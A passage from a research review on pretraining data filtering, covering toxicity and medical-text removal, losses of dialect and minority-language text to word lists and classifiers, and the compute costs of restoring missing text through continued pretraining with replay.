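Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favours the model trained with 4chan data, because steering also damaged it more. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23 nats, compared with 0.12 for the clean model. Comparing them at similar damage is fairer, and the result still holds. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity and much lower loss than strong steering of the clean model.

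The lowest toxicity scores are less trustworthy because garbled text may score as harmless, and strong steering made the model trained with 4chan data worse at predicting text. Its loss rose by 0.61 nats, so it gave the true next token little more than half the probability it had given before. Welbl and colleagues also found that human raters often disagreed with high automatic toxicity scores after a model had been strongly detoxified.

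With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's. With preference training, toxicity was lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

Li and colleagues found that ordinary later methods easily reduced the toxic writing caused by extra text, and reduced it further than in a model that had never trained on 4chan. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more than a million labelled examples, counting repeats, didn't fully make up for missing text. Together the two studies are probably the best evidence in any domain that filtering is harder to reverse than upweighting, but they don't test equivalent repairs. Li and colleagues tried several ways to reduce toxicity, while Longpre and colleagues tried only labelled examples to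 make up for the missing text, and never trained the model on the text itself.

Li and colleagues' design doesn't separate the effect of toxic text from the effects of more data and more conversation. Adding 4chan increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens and introduced conversations into a corpus of web pages. A model trained on C4 plus the same amount of polite forum conversation might have improved too. In the running example, the team that upweighted arguments about films and tax policy might get some of this benefit with very little abuse in its data.

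### When never having seen a subject helps

Rathi and Radford found almost the opposite in medicine. They fine-tuned chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions with a single sentence and answer ordinary requests normally. They ran this training with three random seeds, then tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused the new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests hardly any more often. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical tokens in as context, refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

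A model trained without medical text learns to refuse medical questions better than one trained with it, which is surprising if models need toxic text to recognise toxicity. Rathi and Radford argue that the two tasks differ. To refuse health questions, the model only has to notice tokens it never learned to predict. Toxic text offers no such clue, because it consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has often seen in harmless sentences, and its toxicity comes from how someone uses them.

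This account fits the tests of activations described earlier. Filtered models could recognize medical text, with a small disadvantage that shrank as the models grew, but they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. Both subjects are unfamiliar to a filtered model, so it can't use unfamiliarity to tell them apart. Rathi and Radford accept that this limitation rules out fine control over several removed domains at once.

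The account doesn't explain why the unfiltered model learned to refuse more selectively than the document-filtered one. A document filter leaves stray medical words in the documents it keeps, which probably blurs the line between familiar and unfamiliar tokens, but the unfiltered model has no such line at all. Rathi and Radford also didn't test whether the token-filtered model would refuse questions on some other subject it knew nothing about, as it should if it is reacting to unfamiliarity.

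O'Brien and colleagues noticed a similar split in their safety research. Filtering seems to protect durably against unwanted scientific knowledge, but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. They discuss a suggestion from earlier work that a model sometimes has to understand a harmful behaviour to resist it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), one source of that suggestion, describes rewriting harmful documents with explanations of the harm to preserve their useful information.

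For the team that filtered out online argument, moderation is closer to the neurology test than to the refusal test, because the model has to tell teasing from abuse when both come from the same forum and use the same words. The model could easily detect that a post came from a forum, but that wouldn't help it separate the two.

### Would the withheld text repair the deficit?

Nobody seems to have continued pretraining a toxicity-filtered model on the withheld text and then retested how well it identifies toxicity. Nor does anyone seem to have repeated Longpre and colleagues' filtering experiment on a model larger than their 1.5-billion-parameter one. Current commercial models are far bigger, and the size of the deficit in them is unknown.

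The protein experiments give some reason to expect that a repair would work, because training on the withheld sequences closed a gap that remained after training on labelled examples. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 164 million tokens per test, or 0.09% of pretraining, all of them from labelled examples for one task. A few billion tokens of ordinary text could still remove a deficit that this fine-tuning did not.

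Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) ran the closest experiment on language in *HateBERT*. They started from BERT, an early language model that Google pretrained on Wikipedia and books. That text was not filtered for toxicity, but it contains very little forum abuse. They continued BERT's pretraining on 1.5 million comments (43 million tokens) from Reddit communities that the site had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. This took 100 passes through the comments and 18 days on one GPU. They then fine-tuned the original and retrained models on the same labelled tweets and compared their F1 scores, which combine the share of abusive tweets a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

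| Task | BERT | Retrained on banned communities |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| Abusive language | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| Hate speech against migrants and women | 48.0 | 51.6 |

The first two rows use the same tweets with different labels. "Offensive" includes any profanity, and the gain on that label was no larger than the variation between runs. "Abusive" covers only language meant to hurt a person or group, so the model has to tell an insult from a stray swear word, and the gain was 3.8 points. The extra text seems to have helped most with this finer distinction, which is what filtering would damage on Rathi and Radford's account. But the improvement didn't always transfer. After fine-tuning on the hate speech data, the retrained model did about three points worse than BERT on the other two tasks.

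The amount of text may have mattered. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) reports that earlier attempts to continue BERT's pretraining on existing hate-speech datasets brought no improvement.

Caselli and colleagues compared their model only with the original BERT, so the gain could have come from learning how people write on social media in general, rather than from the abuse in particular. Gokhale, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Love Not Hate*, tested this in Marathi and Hindi. They collected about 40 million tweets in each language and used a classifier to pick out the million most hateful and the million least hateful. Then they continued pretraining an existing model on each set, on a random million, and on all 40 million. The table gives F1 scores after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

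| Test | Starting model | Most hateful | Least hateful | Random | All 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, two classes | 89.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Marathi, four classes | 79.6 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Marathi, shared task | 86.8 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Hindi, shared task | 76.0 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| Hindi, four classes | 46.5 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 46.1 | 50.8 |

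Training a model on hateful tweets worked better than training it on the least hateful ones on only one of five tests, and it made the model worse than before on four. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that earlier gains from hateful text may have come from adapting the model to social media.

This is a serious objection to reading *HateBERT* as a repair, but it doesn't show that hateful text is useless. Annotators labelled 2,000 randomly chosen tweets in each language and judged 37% of the Marathi tweets and 40% of the Hindi ones to be hateful. The full collections therefore contained roughly 15 million hateful tweets each, along with even more harmless ones, and the models trained on them improved on every test. A model may need plenty of both, from the same places and in the same style, to tell them apart. If so, a developer repairing a filtered model should restore toxic threads together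 with the ordinary conversation around them, rather than only the worst posts.

A developer who no longer has the withheld text might ask another model to write some. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tried this for detoxification, the task of rewriting toxic text politely. They had Llama 3 and Qwen models produce toxic versions of neutral sentences, then trained detoxification models on the results. These did up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written text, which Pletenev and colleagues attribute to the small, repetitive stock of insults in the generated text. Toxigen is also machine-generated, which may be one reason why filtering barely lowered scores on it. Training on generated abuse might restore a model's performance on tests of that kind but leave it poor at recognizing toxic text written by people.

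## What is lost when filters remove dialects and minority languages?

The team that filtered out online argument probably also removed a lot of dialect. People write in dialect mostly when they write informally, so a filter aimed at rude or repetitive text tends to remove it, even if the team has no opinion about dialects. Other filters similarly remove text about minorities and text in small languages.

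Most of the research concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak and that has its own consistent grammar. For instance, "be" in "He be driving" indicates that he drives habitually. Researchers usually compare African American English with the mainstream English associated with white Americans.

### What word lists remove

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without its obscene-word filter. The filter's word list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The researchers sorted documents by dialect using a model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The filter removed 42% of the documents assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to mainstream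 English.

The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and its sexual terms catch pages about sexual orientation. When Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Of all the removed documents they sampled, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

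The removal rate for text that people really wrote in African American English could be higher or lower than 42%, because the classifier behind that figure often mislabels documents. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier and counted 447,032 African American English documents in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. They then asked three native speakers to read some of the documents. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of documents that the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those it gave more than 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or artists' names.

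Word lists also affect text about women. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and looked up the people named in those pages in Wikidata, a public database. They then applied seven filters to the samples. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of these filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonized countries and minorities such as African Americans.

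| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

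The word list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, while the quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often and removed far more text overall. Some of the difference comes from pornography. Among Western women, pornographic actor was the occupation the harm filters removed most often, and many developers would want to filter it. The study covers only people well known enough to have a database entry, so it doesn't show how filters treat women's own writing.

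A newer audit is similarly hard to interpret. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. The C4 word list flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the sample excludes sentences that no filter flagged, these percentages don't measure how likely a filter is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

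The same list flagged 99% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while a classifier based on HateBERT flagged 0.4%. A gap that large may come from a batch of similar pages rather than a general pattern in text about Central Americans.

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so typical removals may be easier to defend. Even if the true figure were half as high, the filters would still be discarding a lot of text that readers would keep.

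### Classifiers that misjudge dialect and informal prose

Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels, and annotators who don't know African American English often label harmless examples as toxic. Welbl and colleagues found a sign of this when they had their model continue tweets in African American English and mainstream English. The Perspective classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic for 72% of the African American English tweets and 59% of the mainstream ones. But when human raters judged 100 continuations of each kind on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.11 for African American English and 0.10 for mainstream English.

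Quality classifiers cause losses because of the examples of good text they are trained on. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The filter learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The researchers used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers.

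With other factors equal, a newspaper in an entirely urban county scored about seven percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county. Doubling local home values added one point. These effects are modest, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores. Subject and style mattered more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I" or "you", as strangers on a forum constantly do, lowered an article's score by five points. The filter's scores also had little to do with accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same.

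GPT-3's developers used these scores to sample documents. A low score made a document less likely to be kept but didn't rule it out, so the scores can't be read as removal rates.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) measured what filters remove, using 10.3 million websites whose "about" pages describe who runs them. Removing the 10% of pages that its version of the GPT-3 filter scored lowest eliminated 33% of the pages by home inspectors. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organizations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organizations can afford editors. A widely used set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organizations' pages. Much of what a quality filter removes therefore depends on subject matter, and it removes product listings more often than personal blogs.

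Filters score dialect lower than informal writing in general. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters on web pages, and 13 of them scored African American English lower than mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good text, so prestigious reference texts can't fully explain the lower scores.

African American English made up about 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb, a general web corpus, but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages that Glarou and Jaggi used. Even their "unfiltered" models were therefore trained on almost no text in this dialect.

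### How language detectors lose small languages

Developers also use language detectors, either to keep only English or to sort text by language. Lucy and colleagues found that one common detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an East Asian website as a page from a northern European website, although every page had already passed another English detector. Some of the pages contained translations. Others were in English but full of product, personal and place names that the detector didn't classify as English.

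For a small language, the trouble starts with arithmetic. Suppose a language makes up a share s of all web pages, the detector finds a share r of them, and it wrongly assigns a share f of all other pages to that language. The share of pages with the right label is

precision = s × r / [s × r + (1 − s) × f].

If one page in 100,000 is in a given language, and a detector finds 95% of those pages but mislabels 0.1% of the others, only about 0.9% of the pages it collects will be in that language. The rest will be in other languages or in none. The developer can reduce mislabeling by requiring more certainty, but the filter will then usually discard more of the real text.

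*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of keeping text only when two detectors agreed on its language. For Serbian parliamentary speeches in Latin script, this raised precision from 95% to 98% but cut the share of Serbian sentences found from 54% to 29%. For 110 Serbian web samples, the share found fell from 50% to under 4%, but these were hard cases that an earlier detector had got wrong, so the loss on typical pages would be smaller. The two detectors never agreed on tweets by Serbian users, so all of the tweets were removed.

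Fedorova and colleagues nevertheless used this method to build HPLT 4.0, a large multilingual corpus, because it made the fewest false identifications on standard tests. They acknowledge that the method greatly reduces coverage of languages with little text.

Wrong language labels can make text hard to find even when it stays in the corpus. The language detector for the previous version of the HPLT corpus had no category for Serbian in Latin script, and about half of the text it labelled Bosnian turned out to be Serbian. A model trained on the whole corpus could still learn from those pages, but a developer looking for more Serbian wouldn't find them. Some of these losses are easy to prevent. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) reports that converting text to lower case and removing digits and punctuation before detection made the detector more robust to non-standard spelling.

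### How much worse do the models get?

A high removal rate doesn't prove that a model lost an ability, since the model may learn enough from the text that remains. Showing a loss requires testing the model.

Welbl and colleagues pretrained models on versions of C4 that kept 85%, 57% or 22% of the documents, depending on the toxicity threshold. Filtering raised the loss on all text, but more on African American English tweets than on mainstream ones. It also raised the loss more on text about women than on text about men. The original model had almost equal losses on sentences about male and female actors, at 3.412 and 3.414 nats per token, and filtering opened a gap between them.

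Before filtering, the model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, with losses of 3.46 and 3.68. Filtering still increased the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, so it did more than magnify existing weaknesses.

The gap between dialects was already large before toxicity filtering. The original model's loss was 5.53 nats per token on African American English tweets and 4.77 on mainstream ones. The 0.76 difference means the model gave the true next token, on average, less than half as much probability in the African American English tweets. C4's word list may have caused some of this gap, since it had already removed roughly 40% of the documents classified as African American English. Differences in topic and spelling between the two sets of tweets may also contribute. Measuring the list's effect would require training a matching model on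 a version of C4 made without the list and testing both models on the same tweets.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found larger gaps, but it applied several detoxification methods to a finished GPT-2 model instead of filtering pretraining data. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier multiplied its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless mainstream tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. These are loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46 nats.

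Another method adjusts GPT-2's predictions using a smaller model. With this method, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on mainstream English at first, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. In a separate test, people rated the detoxified models' continuations of African American English prompts as less relevant and less fluent than their continuations of mainstream prompts.

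Most of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested work while the model is generating text, so a developer can undo the damage at once by switching them off. Only one, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, changed the model's parameters. Their results show how a toxicity classifier's bias can spread to a language model, but provide little evidence about how hard it is to repair a model that was never trained on the dialect.

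Loss can also understate the damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts at least a share ε of its samples, it can't raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by more than

−ln(ε) / n.

With an acceptance rate of one in four and a document of 100 tokens, the limit on the loss gap is 0.014 nats per token. A filter that rejected every sentence about one group could stay within that limit if the group was mentioned rarely enough. The proof covers only filters on output, but it suggests that a small loss gap is weak evidence of fairness for other filters too.

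These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and date from 2021 or earlier, so we can't assume the gaps are the same size in current models. But recent studies show that dialect still affects how AI systems behave. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) cites several audits that found dialect bias even in models trained to follow human preferences.

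*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators. The researchers added typing errors to prompts in standard American English until, by one numerical measure, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The filters still treated the dialect prompts worse, so unusual spelling alone doesn't explain the penalty. But a system that penalizes a dialect may still understand it well, so these results don't measure how much understanding a model loses when dialect is filtered out of its pretraining data.

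### What a cheap repair can supply

Grammar should be the easiest part to restore, because a dialect has a limited number of grammatical rules. Deas and colleagues used a detector that covers 17 constructions of African American English, including habitual "be" and dropping "is", as in "He at home". A program could apply rules like these to standard English and produce as much training text as needed. The developer could then train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. This would take little compute, and removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly.

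A model that learned in this way that "He at home" means "He is at home" could then use what it already knows to answer a question containing that phrase. Gaber and colleagues' results give some reason for optimism, since African American English and mainstream English share most of their vocabulary.

Rewriting a newspaper article about tax in a dialect's grammar doesn't add the dialect's own words, jokes told within the community, or the name that residents use for a neighbourhood. The article is still about tax, so it also doesn't teach the model which subjects people discuss in dialect and when they switch out of it. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), a study of how language models form impressions of people from their writing, uses real tweets rather than synthetic or paired text to keep these connections between dialect and topic.

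Human translation can distort a dialect too. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* examines a dataset for which crowdworkers translated African American English tweets into standard English. Their instructions also required changes to vocabulary and formality. A model trained on such pairs might learn that the dialect is just casual English.

A rewriting program also needs a frequency for each rule, because speakers differ by region and class, and a program that used every feature in every sentence would produce a caricature. Filtered web text is an unreliable guide to these frequencies. Deas and colleagues found that dropping "is" was the most common feature in C4 before the word list was applied, but far less common after it.

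The target may be easier to reach than it seems, because a model can understand a dialect without writing in it. Finch and colleagues (2025, cited by Deas and colleagues) found that African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. An adapter that helped a model understand these users without imitating their dialect might satisfy many of them, even if the model still missed local references.

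Grammar rules would help much less with a separate language because it has its own vocabulary. The developer would need text in the language itself.

### Finding the text again

Computing cost would hardly limit a developer who wanted to restore African American English to a model trained on C4. The word list removed about 166,000 documents that the classifier assigned to the dialect. At 500 tokens each, which is close to the average length for such documents in another web corpus, that is 83 million tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 4 exaFLOPs, or less than $20 at the protein researchers' prices. The developer could afford many passes if one were not enough.

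The effect of C4's word list is unusually easy to check because Dodge and colleagues published versions of the dataset with and without it. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and found that developers now seldom release their filtering scripts or the results. In its report on the Gemma models, for example, Google mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content but gives little detail. Outsiders can't tell from such a description which dialects lost text, and they can't use it to recover that text.

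The original pages often survive in web archives. The HPLT project alone had collected about 7.2 petabytes of archived web data by 2025, according to *HPLT 3.0*. But finding a dialect in an archive requires a detector, and detectors contributed to the loss in the first place. Fewer than half of the documents that the dialect classifier selected from C4 contained recognizable features of African American English, and raising the classifier's probability threshold made the selection worse.

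Much of the text that a classifier finds is a poor example of the dialect. Native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 documents in which they recognized the dialect's features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have a human author, and others came from companies imitating the dialect to sell something. About 12% of the documents that the classifier selected from C4 shared substantial passages with hip hop lyrics, which are real uses of the dialect but don't resemble a question to a chatbot.

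Upweighting is therefore a weak substitute for restoring the removed text. Repeating the surviving documents would also repeat the advertisements and lyrics among them. Repeating good text a few times can help when there is little of it, but it doesn't add new speakers or subjects.

Everyday conversation would be more useful, but few transcripts of it are online. This scarcity is a bigger obstacle than filtering. Most of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested favored transcripts of natural African American speech over tweets or lyrics in the dialect. Their own collection held 11,787 passages averaging about 60 words, or roughly 700,000 words in total. By the earlier estimate, teaching a model 10,000 facts with 20 exposures each takes 4 million tokens.

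Commissioning new text would help, but it costs money and needs people's consent. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text without involving the community could expose private information or spread further misrepresentations. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people also don't want their writing in a training corpus.

The team that removed online argument would avoid most of this if it had saved the threads it filtered out. Restoring them would bring back the dialect in its original context, along with the film arguments, and the team would not need a classifier to find the dialect.

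## What does continued pretraining cost as a remedy?

Continued pretraining is the usual remedy for missing text, because fine-tuning on labelled examples may not fully make up for it and retraining from scratch means paying for pretraining twice. The developer obtains the missing text, mixes it with some of the original pretraining data, raises the learning rate and then lowers it, trains, repeats the post-training that made the model an assistant, and evaluates the result. The training run costs little compared with the original pretraining, but the other steps can fail, and some cost more than the run.

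### Obtaining the text

Developers usually collect billions of tokens to adapt a model to a whole field. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) lists earlier runs that used from 15 billion unique tokens for a medical model to 620 billion for a coding model.

Continued pretraining on a very small corpus can make the model worse. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B directly on 1.3 million tokens of articles and short books, it answered questions about those texts less accurately than before. They suspect that heavy training on such narrow text damaged the model's general English. Loss on the training text keeps falling as the model memorizes, so it would not reveal this failure.

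The order of the training data also matters. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) got poor results when they trained on a corpus one domain at a time, and they recommend mixing the domains. The team that removed online argument should therefore mix its film threads with its tax threads.

### Mixing in replay

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how much replay reduces forgetting. They pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English, then continued for 200 billion tokens on German web pages. Replay replaced an equal amount of German text, so every continued run used the same compute. They also trained a model from scratch on all 500 billion tokens. Before the German training, the loss on the Pile was 2.17. The table shows the final losses.

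| Replay share | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Retrained from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 1.39 nats, so the model gave the true next token about a quarter of the probability it had given before. Replay at 1% prevented half of that increase, and replay at 25% prevented nearly nine tenths of it while adding only 0.05 nats to the German loss.

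The continued model with 25% replay also did better on German than the retrained model, despite training on fewer German tokens (150 billion versus 200 billion). A model doesn't necessarily learn less from text it sees late in training. Recency probably helped, since German made up 75% of the continued model's final training text but only 40% of the retrained model's.

In a milder test, Ibrahim and colleagues switched the pretraining data of a model with about 10 billion parameters from the Pile to a newer English corpus. With 5% replay, the model's average loss came within 0.02 nats of a fully retrained model's. Its loss on the Pile still rose slightly, from 1.75 to 1.79.

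Averages like these can hide where the forgetting happens. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted models to legal text and to German and found that some categories of knowledge deteriorated much more than others. A fixed share of replay helped every category, but the most fragile ones still lost the most. *When to Review* (2026) notes that uniform replay devotes training to examples the model already remembers.

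Thede and colleagues' alternative scores each candidate text by how much there is to gain from it:

- old text: current loss − loss of the original model
- new text: current loss − loss of a model trained only on the new text

The model then trains on the highest-scoring candidates of both kinds. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text this way, its general loss rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 under a fixed 10% replay, and it learned the legal text equally well. But the method scores twice as many tokens as it trains on. At two operations per parameter for each scored token, that adds about two thirds to the compute. The developer must also train the comparison model first.

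Someone working with a downloaded model often has no pretraining data to replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had the model write its own. Given only the marker that opens a document, the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B produced text resembling its pretraining data. They then trained it on a hardware description language while penalizing any change in its predictions on the generated text:

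total loss = loss on new text + λ × D_KL(original model, current model).

D_KL measures how far the current model's predictions have moved from the original's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, forgetting almost disappeared. The method suits a filtered model well because the model's own output covers the retained domain, which the developer wants to protect.

Replaying another model's pretraining data is riskier than replaying the model's own. When Marek and colleagues replayed Olmo 3's pretraining data with ordinary next-token training, the Llama model forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because it had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text. The same data did not have this effect when they used it only to penalize changes in the model's predictions.

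### Raising and lowering the learning rate

Pretraining normally ends at a low learning rate. In Ibrahim and colleagues' German runs, a model that stayed at that rate forgot the least but also learned the least German. Raising the rate tenfold, back to its earlier peak, and then gradually lowering it again gave a lower German loss. A higher peak increased both learning and forgetting. The length of the initial rise made little difference after 50 billion tokens, though skipping it caused a temporary jump in the loss. A developer can spot a badly chosen rate early, because the loss on new text barely falls if the rate is too low and the loss on old text climbs if it's too high.

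Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay also helps a model learn the new text. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens, with 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions as the target. With the right share of replay, a model did as well as one given up to 1.87 times as much target text without replay. The benefit was greatest when the first stage of training had contained no target text. In a test with code, replay no longer helped when three quarters of the target text was already in the first stage. Replay is therefore most useful for a model whose developers filtered out the target domain.

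*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports that the benefit of saving new text for the end of training depends on the learning rate. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text, then continued for 21 billion tokens, of which 10% to 48% were mathematics. When the rate fell throughout this second stage, mixing the mathematics with web text worked better than saving it all for the end, when the updates were too small to make full use of it. At a constant rate, saving it for the end worked better. In all 19 sweeps, the best approach was to keep the rate high after the new text entered and lower it only during the last 10% to 40% of the period containing that text.

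The checkpoint from which the developer resumes training matters even more. Kotha and Liang compared ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from a finished model and raises the learning rate again, with a single schedule that introduces the target text before the rate has fallen. The single schedule used the target text 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently. Nobody knows whether the advantage is as large for big models trained on billions of tokens of new text. If the lower figure held at that scale, a team that resumed from a checkpoint saved before the rate's final reduction could get as much from 20 billion tokens of threads as it would otherwise get from more than 50 billion.

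At least one recent result counts against late repair. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) pretrained models on 128 billion tokens and introduced computer code at different points. When code entered early, a share of 80% gave the best results on code after fine-tuning. When it entered after 105 billion tokens, 80% did much worse than 10%, so a larger share couldn't make up for the delay. By then the learning rate had probably fallen to less than a fifth of its peak, which would explain why late code helped less but not why 80% did worse than 10%. The result is evidence for the asymmetry, though the models in this test had only 70 and 160 million parameters.

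### Running the training

An H100, a GPU that many developers use for training, can perform up to about 990 trillion operations a second. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* assumes that training achieves 34% of that speed and that an H100 costs $4 an hour. Under these assumptions, $4 pays for one hour of training, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

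For a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion new tokens, the compute is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 4.8 × 10²¹ operations,

which takes about 4,000 H100-hours and costs about $16,000. Replay adds to this. If a share ρ of the training text is replay, then

total tokens = new tokens / (1 − ρ),

so 25% replay raises 100 billion tokens to about 133 billion. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts just the active ones. The last row of the table shows the cost of retraining from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as many as the Apertus models had in their original pretraining.

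| Training | 8 billion parameters | 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion new tokens | 4,000 H100-hours, $16,000 | 50,000 H100-hours, $200,000 |
| The same with 25% replay | 5,300 H100-hours, $21,000 | 66,000 H100-hours, $260,000 |
| Retraining from scratch | 600,000 H100-hours, $2.4 million | 7.4 million H100-hours, $30 million |

Continued pretraining with replay costs about 0.9% as much as retraining. Filtering can cost a similar amount. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. In the running example, continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of forum threads with 25% replay would cost about $4,200 for an 8-billion-parameter model, while retraining it on the full trillion tokens would cost $160,000. The restoration budgets measured in 2026 were even smaller.

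These figures leave out failed runs, staff and the pilot runs needed to choose a replay share. Ibrahim and colleagues found that differences between replay shares appear very early in training, so the pilots can be short.

Continued pretraining can also fail because the model has too little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, then trained it on Spanish. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on forgetting. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The original Apertus 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and these experiments don't show how much spare capacity a much larger model has at that ratio. If capacity were the problem, replaying more of the original data would shift the trade-off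 between the losses on old and new text but wouldn't remove it.

### Repeating post-training and evaluation

Continued pretraining on a base model produces another base model, so the developer has to repeat everything that came after pretraining. At the same prices, repeating the 159 billion tokens of fine-tuning for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model would cost about $25,000, which is more than it would cost to add 100 billion tokens of missing text with replay.

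Restoring the text at an earlier stage of training costs more. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran et al., 2026) describes how Liquid AI, a company that makes models for personal devices, improved support for several languages in a model with 8.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active. The full model received 400 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then 2.4 trillion tokens of midtraining, then post-training. By the formula above, the continued pretraining cost about $12,000 and the midtraining about $71,000. Liquid AI presumably needed the midtraining for its new model anyway, but a developer who returned to an old checkpoint only to correct a filter would have to pay for midtraining again.

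A developer could instead continue training the finished assistant while trying to preserve its behaviour. Marek and colleagues used a penalty that kept the chat model's scores on science and general-knowledge tests almost unchanged, but they did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

Checking only multiple-choice scores can miss damage. In one of Liquid AI's trial runs, a mostly English training mixture left those scores intact but made the model worse on a broad range of tests that required it to write answers. Including much more text in other languages fixed the problem.

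### Adding a language

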